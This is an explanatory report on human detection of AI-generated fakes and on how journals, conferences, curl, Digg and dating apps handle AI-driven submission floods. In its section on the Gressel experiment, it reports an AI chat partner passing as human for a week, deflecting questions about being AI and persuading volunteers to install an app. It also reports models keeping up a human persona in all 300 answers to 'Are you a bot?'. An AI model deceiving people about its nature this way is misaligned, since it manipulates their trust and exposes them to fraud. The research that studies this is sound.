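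### How well people detect fakes

The most common experiment shows people a mixture of genuine and AI-generated material and asks them which is which. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on the subject in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. According to a summary by the content-protection company Ceartas, people were right about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for still images.

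Most of the errors come from judging fakes to be real. Ceartas reports that people recognised only 25% of high-quality fake videos, which is worse than chance. Viewers who see nothing wrong with a video tend to call it real, so they do badly on fakes and better on genuine videos. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, viewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

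Training helps a little. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection, but advised caution about what this means in practice. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, call the results of such training mixed. Detection software can also help, but when it is wrong, it can lead people to abandon a correct judgment.

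Fakes seem to be hardest to spot in text, which is all people have to judge by in letters, reviews and chat messages. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) describes an experiment in which people identified fake political speeches more accurately when they had sound and pictures than when they had only the words.

Many of the pooled studies used fakes from tools that are now obsolete, so 55% is probably too high for today's fakes. Accuracy may not have fallen much, though, since *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) notes that untrained people were already near chance on high-quality fake faces in many earlier studies. Laboratory tests make detection harder than some real encounters do, because viewers can't ask questions, whereas an interviewer can ask a candidate to hold a hand in front of his face. But they also make it easier in one respect, because viewers know that some of the material is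 fake, while people on a dating app usually aren't looking for fakes.

### A week of texting with a machine

Gressel and colleagues tested people who were not trying to spot synthetic participants. They modelled their experiment on how scam compounds operate, which they had pieced together from interviews with insiders. A romance scam there has three stages. Workers first send mass messages, such as texts supposedly sent to the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. They then chat every day with the remaining targets for weeks or months. Once a target trusts them, a senior specialist takes over and steers the target to a fake investment site.

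In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which are almost entirely scripted typing. (The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division.) From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed said their operation used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, adjust their tone and draft replies to victims' messages. None described a scam that software ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model. A compound would therefore save less by automating than a fraudster who pays ordinary wages.

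The researchers told volunteers from a university community and its wider network that they would get to know two people online. One partner was a member of the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extra software split the AI's replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, and summarised each day's chat so the AI could refer back to it. Volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

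Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They sent most of their messages to the AI partner and rated it higher on overall trust, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection. On two narrower scales, reliability and trust in online contacts, the difference could have been due to chance.

The compliance rates of 46% and 18% mean that about ten people installed the AI partner's app and four installed the human's. The paper gives no p-value for this gap, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity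 tool from the AI, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than sending money to a stranger. It tests whether people will do a small favour for someone they have come to like, which scammers do rely on, but the 46% doesn't show how many would invest. The study could not test the first stage of a scam, when most targets stop replying, because the volunteers had agreed to keep talking. The human partners were novices, and an experienced scammer might have done better or worse.

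A sample of 22 is weak evidence of how often software can pass as a friend, but it does establish that software could do so for a week with people who did not expect it. Several volunteers had doubts and talked themselves out of them. One asked their partner about using AI and accepted the reply that he was typing between work projects. When the software forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful.

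After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, but that alone would not explain the accuracy, since guessing between two partners is right only half the time. The volunteers had probably noticed the signs and explained them away. Identifying the AI is also far easier for someone who knows that exactly one of two partners is a machine, and people on dating apps don't know that.

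Asking outright is a poor way to detect a bot. The researchers put five questions such as "Are you a bot?" to each of three leading models of the time, 20 times each, while the models played the same persona. The models kept up the pretence in all 300 answers. Moderation filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta did not correctly flag any of 250 simulated romance scams, because the messages were friendly and contained nothing the filters screen for.

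### Fake reviews in a mock store

In February 2020, Akesson and colleagues had 10,000 British adults choose from five headphones, five dash-cams or five cordless vacuum cleaners on a page resembling Amazon, where they could compare the products side by side. The products in each category had the same price, but the consumer group Which? had tested them all and rated one a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy". Participants did not see these ratings. Some received the product they had chosen, which gave participants a reason to choose well. The fake reviews in the experiment always praised the "Don't Buy" product.

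| What shoppers saw | Share choosing the worst product |
|---|---|
| Genuine ratings and reviews only | 10.5% |
| Inflated star rating | 16.3% |
| Inflated stars and fake written reviews | 23.1% |
| Inflated stars and obviously fake written reviews | 21.5% |
| Inflated stars, fake written reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.7% |
| The same, plus a warning banner | 18.9% |

The obvious fakes worked nearly as well as the others, even though some praised a face cream and others admitted the seller had paid for the review. Shoppers shown these reviews were slightly less likely to say they had read them, so some may have noticed only the stars.

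To estimate how much money the bad choices cost, the researchers gave another 1,000 people full information about the same products and asked what they would pay. On average, they would pay £25.78 for the best headphones and £6.49 for the worst. By this measure, inflated stars and fake text together cost each shopper in the main experiment about £7, or 12% of the £59 that the average choice was worth without fakes. The published loss of 12 cents per dollar seems to be based on this percentage.

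A simple model explains why doubt is only a partial defence. A shopper thinks there is a chance q that a positive review is genuine, and that a fake one would be positive whatever the product was like. Quality is the share of genuine customers who would praise the product, and the shopper starts with some average and variance in mind. The model then implies:

rise in expected quality = q × variance ÷ (q × average + 1 − q)

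Suppose the shopper thinks every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so their initial estimate is 0.5. One positive review raises the estimate to 0.67 if the shopper is sure it is genuine, to 0.56 if q is 50%, and to 0.51 if q is 10%. Doubt shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it, and a seller can compensate by buying more reviews. Consistent with this, shoppers in the experiment who said they distrusted reviews still lost about 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who trusted them. Frequent Amazon users were fooled more often than occasional ones and spent about 30 seconds less on the task.

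The short lesson was a banner that warned of fake reviews and gave tips for spotting them. Akesson and colleagues estimate that it undid 44% of the harm. It is well established that the banner cut the share of shoppers choosing the worst product, by about six percentage points. The estimate of the value recovered, about £3 per shopper, is much less certain, with a margin of error from roughly nothing to £6. Shoppers who saw the banner moved to the mediocre products and were no more likely to choose the best one. They relied less on star ratings and more on brand names, which doesn't help a good new seller without a known brand.

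The design limits what the results show about doubt. Every shopper had to choose a product, so nobody could respond to suspicion by leaving. No group saw the banner on a page without fake reviews, so the experiment can't show how much harm the warning would do when all the reviews are honest. The fake reviews also always favoured the worst product. That fits evidence from Amazon that sellers who buy reviews tend to have worse products, but it makes the loss larger than it would be if some decent products had fake reviews too.

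### Suspicion of honest hosts

A much older experiment looked at whether honest people come under suspicion. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts and asked them to rate each host's trustworthiness out of 100. The hosts had written every profile themselves, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had written the profiles.

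In the first of three studies, 389 participants rated ten host profiles. Those who believed AI had written all of them gave the same average rating, 66.6, as those who believed the hosts had. In the second, participants were told that AI had written some of the profiles and the hosts the rest. The more they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. Each step up a six-point scale of suspicion was associated with a drop in trust of about 2.5 points for hosts with good profiles and less than one point for hosts with poor ones.

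The second study can't show whether suspecting AI made participants rate hosts lower, because participants who disliked a host might have concluded afterwards that a machine wrote the profile. The third study addressed this by first selecting 15 profiles that people tended to think were AI-written and 15 that they tended to think were human-written. Participants who believed that hosts had written all the profiles rated the AI-looking ones 1.8 points higher than the others. When participants believed the set was mixed, the AI-looking profiles lost between 3 and 5 points relative to the human-looking ones, so they were rated lower. The loss was smallest when participants were left to guess which profiles were AI-written, and largest when they had to judge the origin of each profile before rating the host.

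This effect is much smaller than the 17-point gap in the same study between profiles that participants called definitely human and those they called definitely AI. The smaller figure is more reliable because the researchers controlled what participants believed. Still, people who had done nothing wrong were trusted less. Participants largely agreed on which profiles looked artificial, taking lists of facts as a sign of AI and a chatty style as a sign of a person, so a host who wrote in lists would have been suspected repeatedly. Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have reacted similarly, giving less weight to letters written without the platform's tool.

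Jakesch and colleagues measured ratings, not bookings, and few of their participants can have had experience with software that wrote well. Most people now have that experience, and they probably assume that any set of profiles or letters mixes human and AI writing, which is the condition that produced distrust. The first study suggests that the penalty would fade if nearly everyone used AI, because the source of a text would no longer set anyone apart. That would help honest hosts but would not make the profiles more informative.

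### Recruiters and investors judging ChatGPT drafts

Cowgill and colleagues could observe both misplaced trust and misplaced doubt in one experiment because they knew which writers were experts. In 2023, they recruited 343 people with a background in one field, such as data science, and had them write pitches for a job or a start-up in their own field and in one they did not know. Each person wrote unaided first and could then improve the pitch with ChatGPT. Next, 801 evaluators with experience of hiring or investing read eight pitches each, knowing which had been written with ChatGPT's help. They estimated the chance that each writer had real experience in the field, as half the writers did.

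On average, the evaluators put that chance at 45%, whether or not the pitch was written with ChatGPT. They rated the ChatGPT versions slightly better as pitches, at 2.91 out of 5 against 2.83, but did not treat the better writing as a sign of expertise or hold it against the writers.

The evaluators did get worse at telling the writers apart, but the headline figure of 4% to 9% needs some care because it describes proportional changes in two measures of error. The evaluators' uncertainty clearly rose, but the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth went only from 0.304 to 0.308, a difference that could be chance. The more visible change was that evaluators made fewer confident estimates. The share that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%. Evaluators were also willing to pay about $2 more, on top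 of $37, for a background check or market study.

Answering 50% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, and the evaluators did worse than that even on pitches written without AI. The pitches therefore carried little information about expertise that ChatGPT could remove. Employers on Freelancer.com had more information to lose, because tailored letters there did predict good work. The ChatGPT versions were always second drafts, which may explain some of the improvement in quality.

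The same study shows that AI can make a signal more informative. If ChatGPT helps experts more than novices, the gap between their pitches widens and evaluators learn more, but if it helps novices more, the pitches converge and evaluators learn less. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT helped experts more, and evaluators judged them more accurately when the writers had ChatGPT. Experts may have been better able to direct the tool because they knew the vocabulary of their field. Models that need less direction could remove that advantage.

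### Whether trust or doubt costs more

An experiment's design largely determines which error it finds. Gressel et al. and Akesson et al. planted fakes and found that people trusted too much. Jakesch et al. used only genuine profiles, so the only mistake participants could make was to doubt a genuine one. Neither kind of study can show which error is more common outside the laboratory, because that depends on how many fakes there are.

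It also depends on what each error costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a person suspects 45% of fakes and 35% of genuine people, which works out at 55% accuracy when half of them are fake. If a share f are fake, rejecting everyone who seems suspicious is worthwhile when

loss from accepting a fake ÷ loss from rejecting a genuine person > (0.35 × (1 − f)) ÷ (0.45 × f)

| Share who are fake | How many times more costly a fake must be |
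|---|---|
| 1% | 77 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.8 |

When fakes are rare, acting on a hunch makes sense only if a fake does great damage, as a romance scam might. If 5% of a dater's matches were fake and each fake took $2,218 (the median loss reported to the FTC in late 2025), dropping suspicious matches would be worthwhile as long as a genuine match was worth less than about $150 to the dater. The threshold is lower in practice because most fake matches never take any money.

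Gandhi and colleagues' simulation of Amazon suggested that mistaken doubt does little harm to online shoppers, so they probably still lose more by believing than by doubting.

Hiring is different because the two losses fall on different people. An employer with 60 applications loses little by rejecting a genuine applicant on a hunch, but the applicant may miss out on a job. An employer who weighs only the company's own losses will therefore reject people on suspicion more often than is good for employers and applicants overall.

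## Institutional records: peer review and open forums under a flood of submissions

Institutions that take in work from strangers keep records of it. Journals record who reviewed each paper, conferences count submissions, and some open-source projects publish every report they receive, including the wrong ones. These records cover thousands of real decisions that affect careers and money, which an experiment can't match. They are weaker evidence about causes, because surges in submissions don't happen at random. They also miss any fraud the institution didn't look for.

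### From invented referees to corrupt guest editors

Moon supplied referee addresses that led back to himself, an early case of a common fraud. In 2014, SAGE finished investigating a ring of 130 suspicious accounts and retracted 60 papers from one engineering journal. Taiwan's education minister, whose name was on some of the papers, resigned. Over the next three years, BioMed Central and Springer together retracted more than 200 papers for the same reason. Agencies that sold authors help with English and submission seem to have supplied some of the false referees, so authors may not always have known about the fraud.

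In a typical case, the editor saw a suitable scientist's name and a working email address, and soon afterwards received a favourable report with a few minor corrections. The report itself showed little sign of fraud. Editors took a reply from the address as evidence that the named scientist had written it, when it showed only that somebody controlled the mailbox. BioMed Central stopped letting authors suggest referees, which removed the easiest method but did nothing about cases in which the person choosing the referees was part of the fraud.

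Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021 for $298 million, charged authors for each published paper. It published many special issues, which are themed collections run by guest editors from outside the journal. These editors often proposed the theme, invited the papers and picked the referees. In September 2022, Retraction Watch reported that Hindawi and Wiley would retract 511 papers after finding rings of editors and referees who approved one another's work. The number grew as the investigation continued.

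| Retracted | Publisher | Papers | Whom the publisher wrongly relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Informa and others (Moon) | 28 | Referees suggested by the author |
| 2014 | SAGE | 60 | Referees in a ring of accounts |
| 2015 | BioMed Central | 43 | Suggested referees |
| 2015 | Springer | 64 | Suggested referees |
| 2017 | Springer (*Tumor Biology*) | 107 | Suggested referees |
| 2022–2024 | Hindawi (Wiley) | More than 11,300 | Guest editors and their referees |

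Hindawi's total is about 37 times that of the other five cases combined. A corrupt guest editor can fill a whole issue, while an invented referee can approve only one paper at a time. Hindawi also had a reason not to look too closely, because it earned a fee for each accepted paper. Once it did investigate, its business shrank quickly. Wiley paused special issues for several months, expected to lose $35 million to $40 million in revenue in its 2024 financial year, and dropped the Hindawi name. By May 2024 it was closing 19 journals, according to the Wall Street Journal.

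Most of the retracted papers predate ChatGPT. Many came from paper mills, businesses that write papers and sell places on the author list. Their tools were often crude. Researchers had found papers in which paraphrasing software had turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", which any attentive referee would have noticed. The papers got through because nobody independent read them, so better AI writing would have made little difference at Hindawi. It should matter more at journals where independent referees do read the papers, because a modern model doesn't make this kind of mistake.

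Paper mills also seem to be growing quickly. Richardson and colleagues estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles doubled about every 15. The first rate depends on what volunteer investigators find, and they have become better organised, so some of the growth may come from better detection. Their evidence on editors is stronger. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors had handled 1.3% of the articles but 30.2% of those later retracted. As with SAGE's ring, the pattern is visible only across many decisions.

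Retraction counts are a poor measure of how much fraud there is at any one time, because they lag by years and depend on how willing the publisher is to investigate. Hindawi's count is high partly because Wiley paid people to go through its back catalogue. A publisher may have no retractions because its referees are honest or because it hasn't checked.

### One in five reviews at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for machine-learning research, makes its reviews public. In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that a chatbot had written some of the reviews he had received, and he offered a reward to anyone who would check the rest of the conference's reviews. Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, did so. Its software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI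 involvement in over half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*).

A false-positive rate of a few percent would undermine a figure like this, as it did many counts of Twitter bots. Pangram therefore ran the same software on reviews from ICLR 2022, before chatbots could write them. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that the software classified none of the more than 10,000 reviews as fully AI-generated and only 12 as edited by AI to any degree. With no errors in 10,000, the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 0.03%, or about 23 of 75,800 reviews. Pangram had an interest in a striking result, since it was about to release the tool and Emi urges conferences to adopt detection. But the check is a good one, and false positives on purely human writing can't account for much of the 21%.

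The check is less informative about what the reviewers did. Some may have read the paper, made notes and asked a chatbot to turn the notes into a review. Nobody was doing that in 2022, so the old reviews can't show whether the software would class such a review as edited or as fully generated. It seems safer to treat 21% as an estimate of how many reviews AI wrote than of how many reviewers let AI judge the paper for them.

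Emi argues that many reviewers let AI form their opinions. Fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human ones, and Emi reasons that the scores would match if reviewers used AI only to polish their own opinions. That doesn't follow, because reviewers who are in a hurry may be both more lenient and more likely to use a chatbot. Individual cases are better evidence. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who complained about "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model could not read the figures. In another case, the authors withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram's software marked as entirely AI-generated.

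All of these reviewers were AI-assisted participants, real people whom the conference had recruited under their own names, so an identity check would have passed them all. But authors and editors could no longer assume that a long, detailed review came from someone who had read the paper, much as employers on Freelancer.com could no longer treat a tailored letter as a sign of effort. Reviewers were also short of time. Plagiarism Today cites a *Nature* report that each had five papers to review in two weeks, unpaid.

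### What the conferences did about it

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In its first public response (ICLR, 2025), the conference said it would use detection software only to decide which papers and reviews to examine, and would act only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

The chairs' later retrospective gives final figures of 19,525 valid submissions, 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, and 5,355 accepted papers (27.4%). ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing for a group of papers, which reviews both detectors classified as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs could weigh this along with other signs of a poor review. Reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews lose their place in future years.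 The retrospective doesn't give the number of reviews flagged or reviewers removed, so outsiders can't compare ICLR's count of flagged reviews with Pangram's 15,899.

ICLR treated papers with invented references more strictly. Software compared each reference with bibliographic databases, and at least three people looked at every paper it flagged before the conference rejected it. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. A nonexistent reference is still much better evidence than a detector's score, because anyone can check whether a reference exists, and the authors can appeal by producing the document. In all, ICLR rejected 779 papers without review for various breaches of its rules.

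The chairs think the final programme met the conference's usual standards. They may be right, but they are assessing their own work, in a year when a leak of reviewers' names also forced them to reset scores and replace area chairs. The acceptance rate can't settle the question, because a conference can accept its usual share of papers and still choose the wrong ones.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, that randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned chatbots and others to one that allowed limited help. The policy made almost no difference to scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, although reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where help was allowed. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a chatbot, and 36.5% of the others admitted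 to something their policy did not allow. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to. The experiment shows that imposing a ban changes little, but because some reviewers broke the rules, it is weaker evidence of what would happen if they obeyed one.

ICML also punished reviewers who broke its rules on AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers connected with them. If the 22.5% rate is typical, 398 would be all the offenders only if the ban had covered fewer than 1,800 reviewers, so most probably escaped punishment. The penalty was still serious, because many reviewers at these conferences are authors who must review to have their own work considered, and a conference can reject that work.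 It can do so only because it knows who they are, an advantage the open forums described below lack.

### STOC's test of understanding

According to the committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why they matter. Identity checks and fact-checking can't screen out such work, because the papers may have real authors and correct proofs. In explaining its 2027 rules, the committee worries about the volume of submissions, mediocre work from people who don't know the field's standards, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

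Under the new rules, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Papers are public, and so are their authors' names, which reverses a 2023 move to anonymous submission. Everyone, including reviewers, may use AI but must disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's instructions treat a paper without a video as withdrawn and let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

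The video is the most interesting of these because it replaces a signal that AI has weakened with one that it has weakened less. In Donath's terms, it is closer to an assessment signal, like a long interview. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow worries about authors who aren't native English speakers and about reviewers' unconscious biases. He also thinks the five-paper limit could hurt students of prolific advisers, who may run out of places. He expects that an AI-generated video would be too expensive for now and that an AI-written script would be easy to notice. But the price of fakes has generally fallen, so expense may not deter people for long.

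STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 with the new rules, and perhaps many more without them. It is hard to say whether the rules held the number down. STOC grew faster than two related conferences that did not have its new rules, which grew by 50% and 66%, but its deadline came later, when the tools were better. ICLR grew faster still, with submissions tripling from 20,000 to 60,000. STOC's list also predates its deadline for videos, and some authors may not have made one.

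Reviewing at this scale takes a lot of time even when every author is honest. Watching all 1,665 videos would take the 99 committee members about seven hours each, which is manageable, but reading the papers takes far longer. ICLR's position is worse. To keep the same number of reviews per paper and the same reviewer workload as in 2026, it would need around 55,000 reviewers for 60,000 papers, three times as many as it had.

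### Clarkesworld's closed inbox

Conferences can at least demand something of their authors, whereas *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, has long taken stories from anyone, including unpublished writers. It pays by the word. In early 2023 it began to receive stories written by chatbots. Its editor, Neil Clarke, attributed many of them to people outside the science-fiction community who were following online advice on making easy money. By his count, he banned about 100 senders in January and about 500 in the first 20 days of February, when around 700 genuine stories arrived. He closed submissions on 20 February.

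A small institution can run out of capacity long before screening stops being worth the effort. About 42% of the stories sent to the magazine were machine-written. By the screening-cost formula, that makes finding a genuine story only 1.7 times as much work, which should have been bearable. But the magazine had a handful of staff, the number of machine-written stories had grown fivefold in a month, and nobody knew where the growth would stop.

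Clarke disliked most of the obvious defences. Detectors made too many mistakes, identity services cost more than the magazine could afford, and a submission fee would have shut out writers from poorer countries, on whom he thought the genre depended. *Clarkesworld* reopened in March with software that moves suspicious stories to the back of the queue, where a person still looks at them. The magazine now costs more to run, but new writers can still submit their work, and a false alarm leads to a delay rather than a ban.

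### curl and the flood that turned genuine

curl's record covers more stages of a flood than any other. curl is a free program for transferring data, maintained by a small team led by Daniel Stenberg, with perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws. In 2025 it began receiving long, professional-looking reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports that were real fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The team had to read about seven reports to find one real flaw at 15%, and twenty at 5%.

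The curl project stopped paying for bug reports on 31 January (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*) and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, to the code-hosting site GitHub. Within a month the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026). He did not credit the missing reward alone, because some people might not have found the new address. GitHub also lacked features the team needed, so on 1 March reporting went back to HackerOne, still without payment.

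Reports then increased again, but this time most described actual problems. Volume doubled, and the share of confirmed flaws returned to 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. In May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The improvement could be due to ending the reward, which removed the motive for careless reports, or to better AI models. Better models seem the more likely main cause, because Stenberg's informal poll found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, and those had not all changed their rewards at the same time.

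Real reports were harder to manage than the fakes had been, because the team can close an invented report but has to fix a real flaw. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that made-up reports have been practically gone since spring, that every one of the hundreds received in recent months involved AI, and that ignoring them would leave users exposed. The team took July off and accepted no reports. Soon after a weekend in October when about ten arrived each day, it decided to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public from 26 October, so that outsiders could help. This lets more people share the work, though Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it saves no work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw.

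The curl team can't dismiss trivial flaws either, because security flaws go into a public catalogue, and if the team refuses to list a genuine one, someone can appeal and have it listed anyway. Many of the new reports concern combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that when curl signed up for a scanning service run by Anthropic, a single email in November listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them low severity.

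At curl, too, visible effort stopped being a reliable signal. A detailed report used to show that someone had spent days on the code. The team now relies instead on a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw on its own machine. AI now writes these as well, but that doesn't matter much, since the team can check whether a reproducer works regardless of who wrote it. Institutions that can test a contribution directly have less need to trust the contributor. Hardly any dating apps or employers can do this, and even curl still has to judge how serious each flaw is, which AI and human reporters both do badly.

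### Digg's two months

Votes can't be tested that way, because a vote has value only if a separate person cast it. Digg, a site where users post links and vote them up or down, was popular in the 2000s and then declined. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its rival Reddit. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, they planned to combine several kinds of evidence to check that participants were genuine, and might have asked members of some communities to prove they owned the product under discussion. The public beta opened on 14 January 2026.

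Spammers arrived within hours of Digg's relaunch. They had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg's old web address, so a link there could lift another site in search results. Spammers could therefore benefit even if their fake accounts fooled nobody on Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts, built its own tools and bought others, and in mid-March it closed the site and announced significant staff cuts. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, as writing that without trustworthy votes and comments, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

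A new forum is an easy target for a Sybil attack. If an ordinary post gets 20 votes, someone with 30 accounts can outvote everyone else, but those accounts would have little effect among the thousands of votes on a popular Reddit post. Accounts on Digg were probably cheap as well. A commenter on Slashdot describes logging in with only a code sent by email, which is even weaker than the phone checks that sellers get around for a few cents. Digg also had no lasting way to punish spammers, who could replace a banned account with a new one, whereas ICML could reject a reviewer's own paper.

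Bots may not fully explain Digg's failure. Mezzell also admitted that the company had underestimated how strongly established sites hold on to their users, according to TechSpot. Most new social networks fail even without bots, and a company may find it easier to blame bots than a lack of interest. Digg has not published how many of its active accounts were fake or how many genuine users were leaving, so outsiders can't tell how much each problem contributed. By November 2026 the site was online again and carrying news items about AI research.

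### The venues that don't make the news

Digg, *Clarkesworld* and curl are well documented because the people who ran them wrote frankly about their trouble. People who adjust a forum's filters and carry on have little reason to write about it, so published accounts can overstate how often venues close. Suppose that 500 venues face a flood of submissions, that 5 close and 4 of those explain why, and that 10 of the 495 survivors describe how they coped. Closures would make up 4 of the 14 published accounts, or 29%, although only 1% of the venues closed.

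Slashdot, the technology forum that carried the news about Digg, may be surviving while turning newcomers away. Its readers commented under the story that it had stopped accepting new members, or at least required them to explain what they would contribute. One had first thought this "incredibly stupid" but later came to agree with it. A site like this keeps working for its existing members, and the people it excludes don't appear in news reports or counts of closed forums. Friedman and Resnick's model predicts that newcomers bear the burden when new identities are easy to create.

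Scientific publishing has a bias in the other direction, because fraud that nobody investigates leaves no trace. The remedy for both biases is to list the institutions before knowing what happened to them. For example, a researcher could list every fiction magazine that accepted unsolicited stories in late 2022, or every open-source project with a public reporting address, and find out which are still open to strangers, how long they take to reply and how many first-time contributors they accept.

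## Tests of defences: what happens when entry is made harder

An institution that wants fewer fakes can raise the price of an identity, the effort each contribution takes, or the penalty for getting caught. All of these also burden honest people, so a fair test would count both the fakes a defence stopped and the genuine participants it turned away. Companies often publish the first number but rarely the second. They also tend to introduce several defences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one worked.

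### Letting only paying guests write reviews

In 2011, Expedia accepted hotel reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site, while Tripadvisor accepted reviews from anyone. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) used this difference to look for fakes without judging individual reviews, by comparing the ratings of about 2,900 American hotels on the two sites.

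The two sites have different customers, so a gap between their ratings proves little by itself. The researchers therefore looked at whether the gap was wider for hotels whose owners or neighbours had more reason to cheat. A hotel can gain by running down a rival only if the rival is nearby. An independent hotel with a small owner also has less to lose from a scandal than a chain with hundreds of hotels. Their estimate of fake negative reviews is a difference between two gaps:

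effect = (Tripadvisor share − Expedia share) for hotels with such a neighbour − (Tripadvisor share − Expedia share) for isolated hotels

Suppose 20% of the reviews of hotels with an independent neighbour are bad on Tripadvisor and 15% on Expedia, while the figures for isolated hotels are 17% and 15%. The gaps between the sites are 5 points and 2 points, so the estimated effect of having an independent neighbour is 3 points. Subtracting the Expedia rate removes differences in hotel quality, because a worse hotel gets bad reviews on both sites.

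The gaps were wider where the incentives were stronger. The researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on Tripadvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had about 120 reviews. Any other cause would have to affect only Tripadvisor and only these hotels, so this is good evidence that requiring a purchase deters fakes. The comparison can't measure the total number of fakes, because any that all hotels bought equally would cancel out.

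Requiring a paid booking before a review should deter hotel owners from attacking rivals more than from praising themselves. An owner who books his own $100 room gets most of the money back and might lose $20 in commission, but he would have to pay a rival the full $100. AI doesn't reduce either cost. Amazon sellers got around a similar requirement by refunding their reviewers.

Expedia's rule also shut out guests who had booked by phone or through another site. Booking.com, Expedia, Tripadvisor and Airbnb have since signed a code of conduct for accommodation reviews, according to the European Commission's *EU Unites Top Travel Brands for Authentic Online Reviews in Tourism* (2026). As a compromise, they pledge to distinguish reviews by verified guests from the rest, so anyone can still write a review and readers can decide how much to discount an unverified one. The code is voluntary, and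 the Commission announced no penalties with it.

### Face checks on dating apps

Tinder's liveness check, Face Check, is probably the largest recent test of a defence against fake profiles. The software compares a new member's video selfie with their profile photos and looks for the same face on other accounts. Tinder deletes the video but keeps an encrypted code computed from the face so that it can check new photos and find duplicates, according to Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025).

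Match Group has given several figures for the results, and they count different things.

| Reported change | App | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60% lower | Tinder | Views of profiles it later identified as bad actors |
| Over 40% lower | Tinder | Users' reports of bad actors |
| 70% lower | Tinder, US pilots | Interactions with scam accounts |
| 20% to 30% lower | Hinge, six countries | Interactions with bad actors |

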